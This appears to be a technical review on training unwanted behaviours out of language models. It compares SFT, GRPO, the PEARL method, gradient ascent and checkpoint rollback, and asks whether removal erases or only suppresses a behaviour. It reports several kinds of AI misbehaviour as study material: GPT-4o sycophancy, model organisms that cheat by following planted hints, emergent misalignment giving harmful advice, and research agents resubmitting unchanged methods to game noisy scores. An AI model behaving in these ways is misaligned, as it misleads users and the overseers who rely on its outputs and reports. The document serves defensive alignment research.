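The estimate also assumes the same behaviour rate on every prompt. If the phrase appears in 95% of the answers to each prompt, about a third of the groups of eight are mixed, meaning they contain answers both with and without the phrase. If the phrase always appears on 95% of the prompts and never on the rest, the average is still 95%, but no group is mixed and the reward cannot change how often the phrase appears. A developer can check this before training by sampling groups and counting how many are mixed.

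Short runs with small groups may produce very few rollouts that depart from a strong habit. The experiments in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) used 60 updates, 16 prompts per update and four rollouts per prompt, which makes 960 groups. If every rollout in such a run had a 99.9% chance of showing the habit, only about four of those groups would contain a rollout without it.

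### Tests of the stall on language models

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of the slowdown. The average update from a prompt approaches zero as the standard deviation σ of its rewards approaches zero, however low the average reward is. In the two-response model, σ is the reward gap times √(p(1 − p)). With many possible responses, a model can vary its wording and still be stuck if all its answers earn the same low score.

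Razin and colleagues tested this on seven text-generation datasets with two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base. They used PPO, the older method that GRPO was meant to simplify. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no variation in reward between outputs. One of these was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a text. Before fine-tuning, the model often continued the text instead of answering, so its outputs all scored about equally badly. After training, they compared how much the reward on each prompt had varied at the start with how much its average had changed. On NarrativeQA the correlation was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for SFT. Reinforcement learning had mostly changed the average reward on prompts where rewards already varied, while SFT had changed it largely regardless of that variation.

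The correlation might instead arise because reinforcement learning never happened to sample a good answer on these prompts. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues built small classification tasks in which they could calculate the average update exactly, without sampling. They first taught each network to spread its probability over several labels per example, and then, for some examples, rewarded a label that was not among them. This setup resembles reversing a trained habit. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while SFT quickly succeeded. For a simplified linear model, they proved that reinforcement learning needs a time of at least the order of 1/σ², while SFT needs at most the order of log(1/σ). At 99.9% and a reward gap of 1, 1/σ² is about 1,000, in line with the two-response calculation. They did not time the learning and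 unlearning of the same behaviour, so they tested the stall but not the symmetry between learning and unlearning.

On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues tried learning rates 10 to 1,000 times higher, more random sampling, and an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability more evenly. None of these improved the training reward, but a round of SFT before reinforcement learning raised it from 0.10 to 0.54. A small round was nearly as effective, because SFT only had to make better answers common enough to be sampled and rewarded. Using 40% of the usual SFT updates on 1% of the examples gave 96% of the reward that followed full SFT.

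The same pattern appears when reward is used to remove a behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) describes using GRPO to stop models from revealing information about a particular subject while keeping them helpful on the broader topic. At every model size, the original models' median rate of revealing the information was at or near 100%. Most runs that started from these models at 3 and 7 billion parameters failed to learn. Runs that began with SFT did learn, and more of their groups contained responses with different rewards. SFT did not remove the behaviour by itself, since the models still revealed the information at rates of 55% to 98% afterwards, but it lowered the rate enough for the reward to work.

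### Withdrawing a reward

If a developer withdraws the bonus for "Let's untangle this" instead of penalising the phrase, and nothing else in the score depends on it, Δ is 0 and the phrase stays on average at the rate it had reached. Individual updates still raise or lower that rate by chance, but *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) shows that both the average update and its random variation approach zero as a policy approaches complete saturation. Near saturation, noise in the rewards therefore cannot remove the habit either.

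A KL penalty changes this by pulling the policy towards a reference model. If the penalty has a coefficient β and the reference model has log-odds z_ref, the equation becomes

dz/dt = η p(1 − p) [Δ − β(z − z_ref)]

The log-odds settle where the bracket is zero, at z = z_ref + Δ/β. If the reference model uses the phrase 5% of the time (z_ref = −2.94) and β is 0.1, a bonus of 1 raises the settling point by 10, to z = 7.06, or about 99.9%. Withdrawing the bonus returns the settling point to 5%, and replacing the bonus with a penalty of 1 lowers it to about 2 in a million.

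The phrase's probability drifts back to 5% slowly. With η = 1, it takes about 1,330 time units to fall from its settling point of 99.9% to 50%, and about 90 more to reach 10%. With a penalty of 1 and no KL term, the same two stages would take about 1,170 and 13 time units. The KL term is initially as strong as the penalty would be, because it exactly balances the bonus at the settling point, but it weakens as the policy approaches the reference, while the penalty stays constant.

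The drift may be hardly noticeable at the coefficients used in real runs. DeepSeek-AI used 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which would pull on a habit at 99.9% about a hundredth as strongly as a penalty of 1. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* set the coefficient to 0, which removes the pull entirely. The drift ends at 5% only if the reference model predates the habit and stays fixed.

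GRPO's division by the standard deviation can weaken the KL term further, because it enlarges the reward but not the KL penalty. In Mroueh's analysis, the log-odds of success settle where

z = z_ref + 1 / (β √(p(1 − p) + ε))

with ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. As p approaches 100%, the square root shrinks and the reward outweighs the KL term more and more. With a reference rate of 5%, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.00001, the settling point is indistinguishable from 100%, so the habit would be far more saturated than in the example above. Mroueh assumes that each round of training comes close to its best possible policy, which a short run may not do. The result is a proof about an idealised form of GRPO, not a measurement of how fast a language model drifts back when a reward ends.

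GRPO's baseline is the average reward of the current group. When a reward is withdrawn, the baseline falls at the same moment, so the missing reward does not register as a result below the baseline. By contrast, an animal that has learned to expect a reward, as Pavlov's dog had learned to expect food, can learn from its absence.

Some older methods use a critic, a second model that predicts the reward. The critic learns from past rewards, so its predictions lag when rewards change. Suppose every response used to earn 1 and now earns 0, while the critic still predicts 1. Every response then looks worse than expected, but the standard update has no effect on average. It lowers the policy's score for each sampled response and raises the scores of the others, and these changes cancel over many samples. Garg and colleagues proposed an update that changes only the score of the sampled response.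 With this update, if the phrase appears in 95% of the samples, its score falls 19 times as fast as that of the direct answer, and the policy moves back towards an even split.

They tested the two kinds of update on MountainCar, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Halfway through training, they swapped the controls for left and right. They compared the updates using the settings that had worked best before the swap. Performance never recovered with the standard update, but it did with the modified one. The modified update's policy also chose actions more randomly around the time of the swap, as one would expect if lower returns were weakening the old behaviour. The advantage was smaller on a second task, Acrobot. The experiment is only a loose parallel to extinction, because the old actions had become harmful, not merely unrewarded, and neither task involved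 a language model.

### Where the probability goes

With more than two possible responses, a penalty on one of them also changes the balance among the others. Mei and Osband simulated a choice between three responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The best response had the highest advantage, about 0.85 against 0.75 for the second best. But the second best was five times as likely, so it initially received more than four times the push. Ordinary training moved towards a suboptimal response and took more than 7,000 iterations to escape it. Similarly, a developer who penalises "Let's untangle this" may get "Let's unpack this" for a long time before the assistant starts to answer directly.

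The length of such a detour depends heavily on the starting point. In a simulation from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a policy with a bad starting point stayed near a suboptimal choice for about eight million iterations. An entropy bonus made it escape much faster, but did not help Razin and colleagues' language models, probably because spreading probability over the enormous number of possible texts rarely makes a good answer more likely.

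These simulations treat the score of each response as a separate number. In a language model, prompts and responses share weights, so training on one prompt can speed up or hinder learning on another. Mei and Osband designed an update that escapes such traps quickly, but they also constructed a case in which shared weights make it fail. In a test with a small image-recognition network, the update still recovered faster than ordinary training.

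Some training methods penalise responses that the model did not produce itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses, often written in advance by people or other models, and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a side effect they call the squeezing effect. A penalty lowers the score of the rejected response and raises the score of every other response in proportion to that other response's current probability. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, responses whose scores rise only a little can lose probability.

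Suppose the assistant has four possible openings. The table shows the effect of a single penalty, with a step size of 1, on a rare opening and on a common one:

| Opening | Before | After penalising the goblin joke | After penalising "Let's untangle this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's untangle this" | 60% | 69.2% | 45.0% |
| "Let's unpack this" | 25% | 20.3% | 35.9% |
| Direct answer | 14% | 10.2% | 18.0% |
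| Goblin joke | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Penalising the rare goblin joke also makes the unpenalised direct answer less likely, and all the probability that the others lose goes to the phrase that was already the most common. Penalising the common phrase makes all the alternatives more likely, and the most common alternative gains most.

Ren and Sutherland tested the prediction with DPO on six small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families. They trained on responses written in advance and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer to 500 of the training prompts. Almost all of these answers, including the preferred ones, became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they measured the text formed by always choosing the model's most likely next word. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the average log-probability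 of the preferred responses by less, from −130 to −90.

If the squeezing effect comes from penalising unlikely responses, making those responses more likely beforehand should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before starting DPO. The probabilities of other answers then fell more slowly. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT chose the resulting model's answers over those of a model trained the usual way 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. Before DPO, the new model was slightly worse, as expected after training on rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly traces the effect in models that process images and text to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already gives a low probability.

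*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that GRPO and methods that make models unlearn information also use penalties. When training begins to remove a habit, GRPO should cause less squeezing than DPO because it penalises responses the model has just produced, which tend to be likely ones. As the habit becomes rare, its few remaining appearances get large negative advantages, up to −2.65 in a group of eight, and the conditions become more like those for the goblin joke. Further penalties may then entrench the most common replacement more than they reduce what is left of the habit. This follows from the mechanism, but Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiments did not test it.

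### Rare behaviours in finite batches

A rare behaviour can also become rarer because it is missing from the samples. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a simplified model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one, and a training target that includes both in fixed proportions. If on-policy training could use the exact average update, the old behaviour would keep its share. Real training estimates the update from a finite batch, and when the batch contains no example of the old behaviour, the update reflects only the new one. The paper's term for this is "old-mode starvation". The old behaviour can then become rarer, which makes it more likely to be missing from the next batch.

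DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on batches of 512 responses. A behaviour that appears in 0.1% of responses would be absent from about 60% of such batches, and one that appears in 0.01% would be absent from about 95%. For preserving a rare behaviour, such as a warning that the assistant gives only in unusual circumstances, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's analysis supports replay, which mixes stored examples of the old behaviour into each batch. This makes the behaviour much less likely to be missing, and weighting the examples to correct for their extra frequency keeps the average update the same. For SFT, the same analysis shows that replay also has to change the average update, because training only on new examples drives the old behaviour's share towards zero. These are mathematical results about idealised mixtures, and a language model, whose behaviours share parameters, may lose a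 rare behaviour faster or more slowly.

Training may fail to reduce an unwanted behaviour that doesn't appear in the samples, so the last traces of the behaviour can survive a long run of training against it.

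## Choosing a way to remove a behaviour

The simplest way to remove a behaviour is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the behaviour appeared. If that is impractical, the developer can train the current model on corrected responses, use rewards to discourage the behaviour, or directly lower the probability of known bad responses. The right choice depends on whether the developer has a clean checkpoint, good answers, or a reliable grader, and on how much training the model will go through afterwards.

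### Restoring an earlier checkpoint

OpenAI restored an earlier model in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI was still testing new fixes after the rollback, according to its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

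A rollback requires a saved checkpoint from before the behaviour, but the developer doesn't have to know the cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together produced the sycophancy by weakening the main reward signal, which had been restraining it. Of these methods, only a rollback is guaranteed to remove everything the update taught the model, because the older weights never contained it.

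A rollback also discards everything else in the update. OpenAI lost changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. The older model may also have a milder form of the same behaviour. OpenAI described the restored version only as "more balanced", and it had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy before releases, so it published no rate of the behaviour for either version. A rollback also doesn't stop the next update from teaching the behaviour again. If the reward or the data caused it, the developer has to change them before resuming training, as OpenAI's experience with goblins in GPT-5.5 illustrates.

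### A common test for the training methods

Often the developer has to keep the current model and train the behaviour out of it. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, Luxi He, Pengcheng Jiang and colleagues compare several ways of doing this on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a fault so they can study it.

The researchers' first organism cheats on multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 2,000 questions, 80% of which contained a planted cue pointing to a wrong option. The cue was, for example, a fake piece of grading code or a claim that a Stanford professor favoured option E. The example answers mentioned the cue partway through the reasoning and then chose the option it pointed to. The researchers call this a narrow-trigger organism because it cheats only when a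 question contains a cue. They made a second one from the smaller Qwen3-4B.

The researchers then tried to remove the cheating with 1,000 new questions that contained cues. They judged each method by how far it reduced the cheating, how well the reduction lasted through further training, and how much general ability the model kept. To measure cheating, they asked each model another 200 questions, both with and without a misleading cue. Among the questions that the model got right without the cue, they counted how often it switched to the wrong answer that the cue suggested.

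The researchers tried to give every method the same number of prompts and updates, but the match is approximate. SFT went through the 1,000 questions three times in batches of 32, or about 94 updates, while GRPO made 60 updates on 16 prompts each. The table shows each removal method's cheating rate and its accuracy on questions without a cue, averaged over three runs. PEARL is the researchers' own variant of GRPO.

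| Model | GPT-OSS-20B: cheating | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: cheating | Qwen3-4B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% |
| Organism | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| After SFT | 5.9% | 57.2% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| After GRPO | 6.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| After short SFT, then GRPO | 7.2% | 56.0% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
| After gradient ascent | 44.7% | 56.8% | 0.6% | 39.5% |
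| After PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

The original models already followed some of the cues, so the successful methods did more than undo the training that taught cheating. The best methods differ by only a few questions. GPT-OSS-20B got about 115 of the 200 questions right without a cue, so a cheating rate of 5.9% means about seven questions and 2.0% means two or three.

### Supervised fine-tuning on corrected responses

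SFT needs good answers to the prompts that trigger the behaviour. Here, each question with a cue came with the correct answer and sound reasoning written by GPT-5.

On GPT-OSS-20B, SFT cut cheating from 70.3% to 5.9% in about 94 updates. Teaching the model to cheat had taken about 188 updates with the same batch size and initial learning rate, and had produced a smaller change, from 26.1% to 70.3%. The two-response model also predicts that SFT removes a habit about as quickly as it teaches one, although this model organism was far from saturation and the two sets of examples differed in more than whether they showed cheating.

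SFT recovered little of the accuracy that Qwen3-4B had lost when it was trained to cheat. On questions without a cue, accuracy had fallen from 53.8% to 46.8%, and SFT raised it only to 47.4%. SFT also depends on which cues its examples cover. If a developer corrects the model's answers to questions with fake grading code but includes none with a professor's opinion, the correction may not carry over to the professor's opinion.

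### Reinforcement learning against the behaviour

Reinforcement learning needs a grader that can detect the behaviour, but it doesn't need example answers. In this experiment, GRPO sampled four responses to each question. The reward was +1 for the correct option, −1 for the planted one and −0.2 for anything else. On GPT-OSS-20B, GRPO worked about as well as SFT.

GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B. The model still cheated on 74.8% of the questions that counted, and its accuracy without a cue fell to 25.1%. After a single pass of SFT, GRPO reduced cheating to 1.3%. The researchers attribute this to the warm-up giving GRPO some normal answers to compare with the cheating ones. However, a lack of such comparisons would have left the model's accuracy unchanged, and it almost halved. The reward may have contributed to this drop. If three responses choose the planted option and the fourth chooses a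 different wrong option, the fourth has an advantage of +1.73, so GRPO reinforces a wrong answer. For this reason, the researchers left responses like the fourth out of PEARL's comparisons.

The warm-up also had a cost. After SFT and GRPO together, Qwen3-4B's accuracy without a cue was 40.8%, compared with 47.4% after SFT alone.

PEARL, short for Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, addresses a further weakness of GRPO. Once training has mostly removed a behaviour, nearly every sampled response is good from the start, so the model gets no practice at recovering from a bad beginning. Safety training often changes mainly the first few words of a response, and a model that gets past them may carry on misbehaving. PEARL therefore makes the model continue from bad beginnings:

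1. Before training, sample 50 responses to each question from the organism, and save those that choose the planted option.
2. If necessary, run one pass of SFT on correct answers.
3. For each update, take 16 questions and sample four responses to each, as in ordinary GRPO.
4. For each question, also cut a saved bad response at a random point within its first 256 tokens. Use the fragment as the start of an answer, and sample four continuations from the current model. Do this twice.
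5. Score only what the current model wrote, and calculate advantages separately for each group of four. Discard any group whose scores do not vary.
6. Update the model on its own continuations, and never on the fragments.

A fragment of reasoning might end just after the model mentions the hint and chooses to follow it. A continuation gets +1 if it returns to the problem and reaches the correct answer, and −1 if it follows the hint.

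Without a warm-up, PEARL reduced cheating to 2.0% on GPT-OSS-20B and 1.6% on Qwen3-4B, and it had the highest accuracy of any removal method on both models. To test whether the bad beginnings were enough by themselves, the researchers also tried SFT on fragments followed by a corrective sentence and a good answer. GPT-OSS-20B still cheated at a rate of 8.4%, slightly worse than with plain SFT. PEARL used up to three times as many rollouts as GRPO, which makes the comparison between them less even.

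Penalties can push cheating into forms that a grader misses. In this experiment, the reward depended only on the final answer, so a model might have kept arguing for the planted option and changed only its last line. The researchers checked for this on 30 questions with cues. In the organism, 33% of the correct final answers followed reasoning that pointed to the planted option, compared with 7% or less after every removal method.

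### Gradient-ascent unlearning

Gradient ascent needs examples of the bad behaviour. It runs SFT in reverse on them, making each example less likely. Developers usually combine it with ordinary SFT on a second set of examples, the retain set, to protect other abilities. The experiment on cheating used 500 examples to forget and gave the retain set five times the weight:

minimise 5 × (loss on the retain set) − (loss on the examples to forget)

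Here, the loss on a response is −log π(y|x).

The two-response model shows why gradient ascent is hard to control. If a phrase has probability p, SFT on direct answers lowers its log-odds at the rate ηp, while gradient ascent on the phrase lowers them at the rate η(1 − p). Starting from 99.9%, gradient ascent therefore begins at a thousandth of its full strength and takes about 1,010 time units to bring the phrase down to 5%, compared with 29 for SFT. Below 5%, SFT would slow down, but gradient ascent runs at almost full strength and never finishes, because the loss it increases, −log p, has no upper limit. The developer has to decide when to stop, and in a real model the continued training can damage other responses that share the same weights.

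The two models in the experiment failed in different ways. GPT-OSS-20B still cheated 44.7% of the time. Qwen3-4B cheated only 0.6% of the time, the lowest rate in the table, but it answered just 0.7% of the questions with cues correctly. It had stopped choosing the planted answer but had not gone back to solving the problem. A developer who looked only at the cheating rate would have picked the most damaged model. The learning rate was a quarter of the one used for SFT, and other settings might have worked better on either model.

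Penalising a text also requires showing it to the model, which may learn something from it. *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) demonstrated this with 2,560 made-up passwords and Pythia-160M, a very small language model. Roger first used DPO to make the passwords unlikely after the word "regular". He then trained the model to produce 95% of them after the word "reverse", while continuing the penalties. The other 5% appeared only as text to avoid, yet after "reverse" the model gave them 13% more probability than guessing would, on average over eight runs.

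This is an early result from an artificial setting. Roger measured the effect at the point in training where it was strongest, and it appeared only in some models and only when less than 25% of the passwords were held back. He also had to freeze half of the network during the penalty stage. Even so, it is a reason to keep examples of what a model should not write free of confidential information, such as passwords or details of unpatched bugs.

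### How long the removal lasts

A developer may continue to train a model after removing a behaviour, and other people may fine-tune it if the weights are public. He, Jiang and colleagues tested both a direct and an indirect threat. They retrained the cleaned-up models on the original cheating examples, and separately trained them on 6,000 maths and coding solutions with no connection to cheating. On GPT-OSS-20B, the cheating rates were:

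| Removal method | Before further training | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Unrelated training roughly doubled the cheating rate for all three methods, but PEARL's rate started lower. With 2,000 cheating examples, none of the methods prevented cheating from returning substantially.

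Part of PEARL's advantage here may come from its extra rollouts. When the researchers ran GRPO with groups of eight rollouts instead of four, without any bad beginnings, the model cheated on over 20% of questions after 2,000 examples. That may be close to PEARL's 21.8% and well below the 36.3% for groups of four.

On Qwen3-4B, the effect of plain SFT lasted better than that of PEARL. The cheating rate was about 7.5% with both methods after 500 retraining examples, but after 2,000 the SFT model cheated less. The researchers suggest that SFT benefits when its examples address the trigger directly, though this doesn't explain why the same examples gave it no such advantage on GPT-OSS-20B.

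Training the GRPO-damaged Qwen3-4B model on the unrelated examples of ordinary reasoning reduced its cheating rate from 74.8% to 5.2% and doubled its accuracy without a cue to 50.8%. Sixty updates of targeted reward training had not achieved this.

These figures cannot show whether GPT-OSS-20B relearned cheating faster than it first learned it, because the training settings differed. The original training went through the 2,000 examples three times in batches of 32, which took 188 updates. Retraining used batches of 128, so it had made only about 16 updates after 2,000 examples. A fair comparison needs the same settings in both cases, as with the researchers' second organism.

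### Emergent misalignment

Some behaviours have no identifiable trigger, so the developer doesn't know which prompts to correct. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as code with hidden security holes, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports this in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice about subjects such as health and law. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when trained with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and the effect was stronger in a version without safety training.

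Wang and colleagues needed very little training to reverse the misalignment of a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. They fine-tuned it on secure code, and after 35 updates of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, reflecting one ambiguous case. (The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another.) Fine-tuning instead on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the insecure code, reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of updates.

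The reversal was incomplete. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 updates. The model retrained on health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Correct examples from another field may therefore stop the malicious answers but leave more of the original fault than correct examples from the same field would. Wang and colleagues caution that other misaligned behaviours may be harder to reverse, and they did not test the reversal on the models misaligned through rewards.

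The researchers found a possible reason for the quick reversal. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many components, to identify one that responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Fine-tuning on bad examples made this "toxic persona" component more active, and artificially weakening it reduced the misalignment. The model had probably learned such characters in pretraining, so the bad examples only had to make one more active, and a few good examples could reverse that.

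*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models. Adjusting a single component returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misalignment. This could serve as a removal method, but it doesn't change the weights, so the developer has to apply the adjustment whenever the model runs.

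He, Jiang and colleagues tested how well such repairs last. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned. When a user said they felt bored, for example, the model suggested taking expired medication. The researchers call this model a broad-trigger organism. Because it had no specific trigger to target, they retrained it on 500 general safety questions. SFT used answers from Claude Opus 4.6, while GRPO and PEARL used GPT-4o-mini's rating of each response as the reward. As with the cheating, removal took less training than acquisition. SFT lowered the misalignment rate to 3.8% in about 47 updates, whereas a single pass through the insecure code takes 188.

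The researchers then trained the cleaned-up models on the insecure code again. They gave the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never seen this code, the same training with the same settings. Its results show how fast a model first acquires the misalignment:

| Starting model | Before insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
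| Cleaned up with SFT on secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| Cleaned up with SFT on safety answers | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Cleaned up with gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.3% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Cleaned up with short SFT, then GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Cleaned up with short SFT, then PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

All of the cleaned-up models in the table became misaligned again more slowly than the original model first did. If the removal methods had only hidden the behaviour, the models might have been expected to relearn it faster, as early neural networks quickly relearned material they seemed to have forgotten. The slower relearning could mean that the behaviour was gone, but safety training may also protect any model against the effects of insecure code, whether or not it was ever misaligned. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to give the original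 model the same safety training and then the insecure code.

Fine-tuning on secure code, the quick remedy from Wang and colleagues, gave the least protection early on. After 2,000 examples the model had returned to 11.3%, not far below the original model's 13.3%. It suits a model that won't be trained on much more bad data.

PEARL's result held up in several checks. GPT-4o-mini had provided both the reward and the evaluation, so the model might have learned only to score well with that judge. When a larger Qwen3 model judged the answers, PEARL's misalignment rate after 18,000 examples was 0.5%, compared with 6.5% for GRPO. On 48 previously unused questions, the rates were 2.0% for PEARL and 5.9% for GRPO. In runs without a warm-up, giving GRPO as many rollouts as PEARL lowered its rate after 18,000 examples from 3.2% to 1.5%, compared with 0.1% for PEARL. Extra sampling therefore explains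 some but not all of PEARL's advantage on this organism.

After training on the 6,000 unrelated maths and coding solutions, every tested model gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. For the cheating organism, the same training had doubled the rate of cheating on GPT-OSS-20B. A developer therefore cannot assume that a removal method that withstands ordinary fine-tuning for one behaviour will also withstand it for another.

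### Automating the search for a method

A developer can also have AI agents try many methods and keep the best. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, and a small open-weight model for each, then gave this task to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score. The agents could read one another's results but could not use a stronger model's answers as training examples.

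For each of three to five benchmarks, the score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method got zero overall if there was any benchmark it failed to improve. They also rejected methods that clearly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

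For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The methods reduced the faults but did not eliminate them. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, the best methods closed about 23% and 29% of the gap.

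The agents' choices give some guidance on which methods suit which faults. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used SFT on non-sycophantic answers the model itself had written, while for power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. For jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and concealed uncertainty, the agents switched from SFT to preference optimisation when the latter scored better. Across all faults, 74% of the methods used the model's own outputs, so a developer may not need a stronger model to write the corrections. Larger training sets did not raise scores. A method's popularity is only weak evidence of its quality, because the agents tended to follow the dominant approach in published research.

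Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in every case, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, since they could refine their methods over about 150 scored attempts and the researchers could not revise theirs. Picking the highest of about 150 noisy scores also makes the best method look better than it is. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 submissions as cheating, and 26 of these were unchanged methods resubmitted in the hope that noise would raise their scores.

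In another test, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Correcting one fault can worsen another, so the agent had to address all ten faults together. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of these improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even if no AI agent sabotages the work, automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that they have fixed a model. The danger is greatest where success is hard to judge. Chen and colleagues chose faults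 that public benchmarks can measure, but a benchmark may still not measure every part of a behaviour.

### Matching the method to the situation

| Situation | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is harming users now | An instruction in the system prompt, as a stopgap | The model itself does not change |
| A recent update caused the behaviour, and the developer can do without the rest of the update | Restore the previous checkpoint | The next update teaches the behaviour again |
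| The trigger is known and good answers are available | SFT on corrected responses | The examples miss some triggers, and later training revives the behaviour |
| A grader can recognise the behaviour, and the model sometimes behaves well on the same prompts | GRPO | The behaviour moves into forms that the grader misses |
| The model almost never behaves well on those prompts, or GRPO has failed | A short round of SFT, then GRPO, or PEARL | The warm-up may reduce general ability |
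| The behaviour has no clear trigger, or other people will fine-tune the model | PEARL | It needs more sampling, and the evidence comes from only two kinds of organism |
| Narrow bad examples made the model broadly misaligned, and it will see few more of them | SFT on a few hundred correct examples, preferably from the same field | The misalignment returns quickly if the bad data does |
| Only examples of the bad behaviour are available | Gradient ascent with a retain set and frequent checks | The model loses other abilities, or learns from the text it should avoid |
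| Several independent benchmarks measure the behaviour | An automated search over methods | The winning method exploits noise or gaps in the benchmarks |

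## Telling whether a behaviour has been erased or only suppressed

A behaviour rate measures only how often a behaviour appears in a model's output. A language model computes each token through a series of layers, with each layer passing its results to the next. If training changes only the last few layers, the earlier ones may still contain everything the model needs to write "Let's untangle this", even if it never writes the phrase again. To distinguish suppression from erasure, a developer has to examine the model's internal activity, test how the model handles the behaviour when it appears in the input, or measure how quickly the model relearns it.

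### Models that certainly still contain the answer

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built models in which facts were known to be suppressed rather than erased. Two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, learned the birthplaces of 108 invented people, each born in one of 12 cities. Kaleem then trained the models to stop giving the answers for 48 of these people, changing only the upper layers (in one version, only the last of GPT-2's 12). The lower layers were unchanged, so the facts were still there. For comparison, Kaleem also trained models that never learned about the 48 people.

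Kaleem compared the suppressed and untaught models using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person gets a higher score in one model than in the other. A value of 0.5 means that the measure does not distinguish the models. For questions about the 48 birthplaces, including reworded ones, the values were between 0.51 and 0.58. Someone who evaluated only the answers would have concluded that the facts had been erased, although the suppressed models still contained all of them.

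### What to measure instead

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a model's internal activity. Kaleem trained probes to predict people's birth cities from the activity in one layer, then tested them on people not used in training. The probes separated the suppressed models from the untaught ones, with AUROC values of 0.81 to 0.91. A related technique, the logit lens, applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer, skipping the later layers. It showed that in the suppressed models, the correct city appeared in the middle layers and disappeared in the retrained layers at the top.

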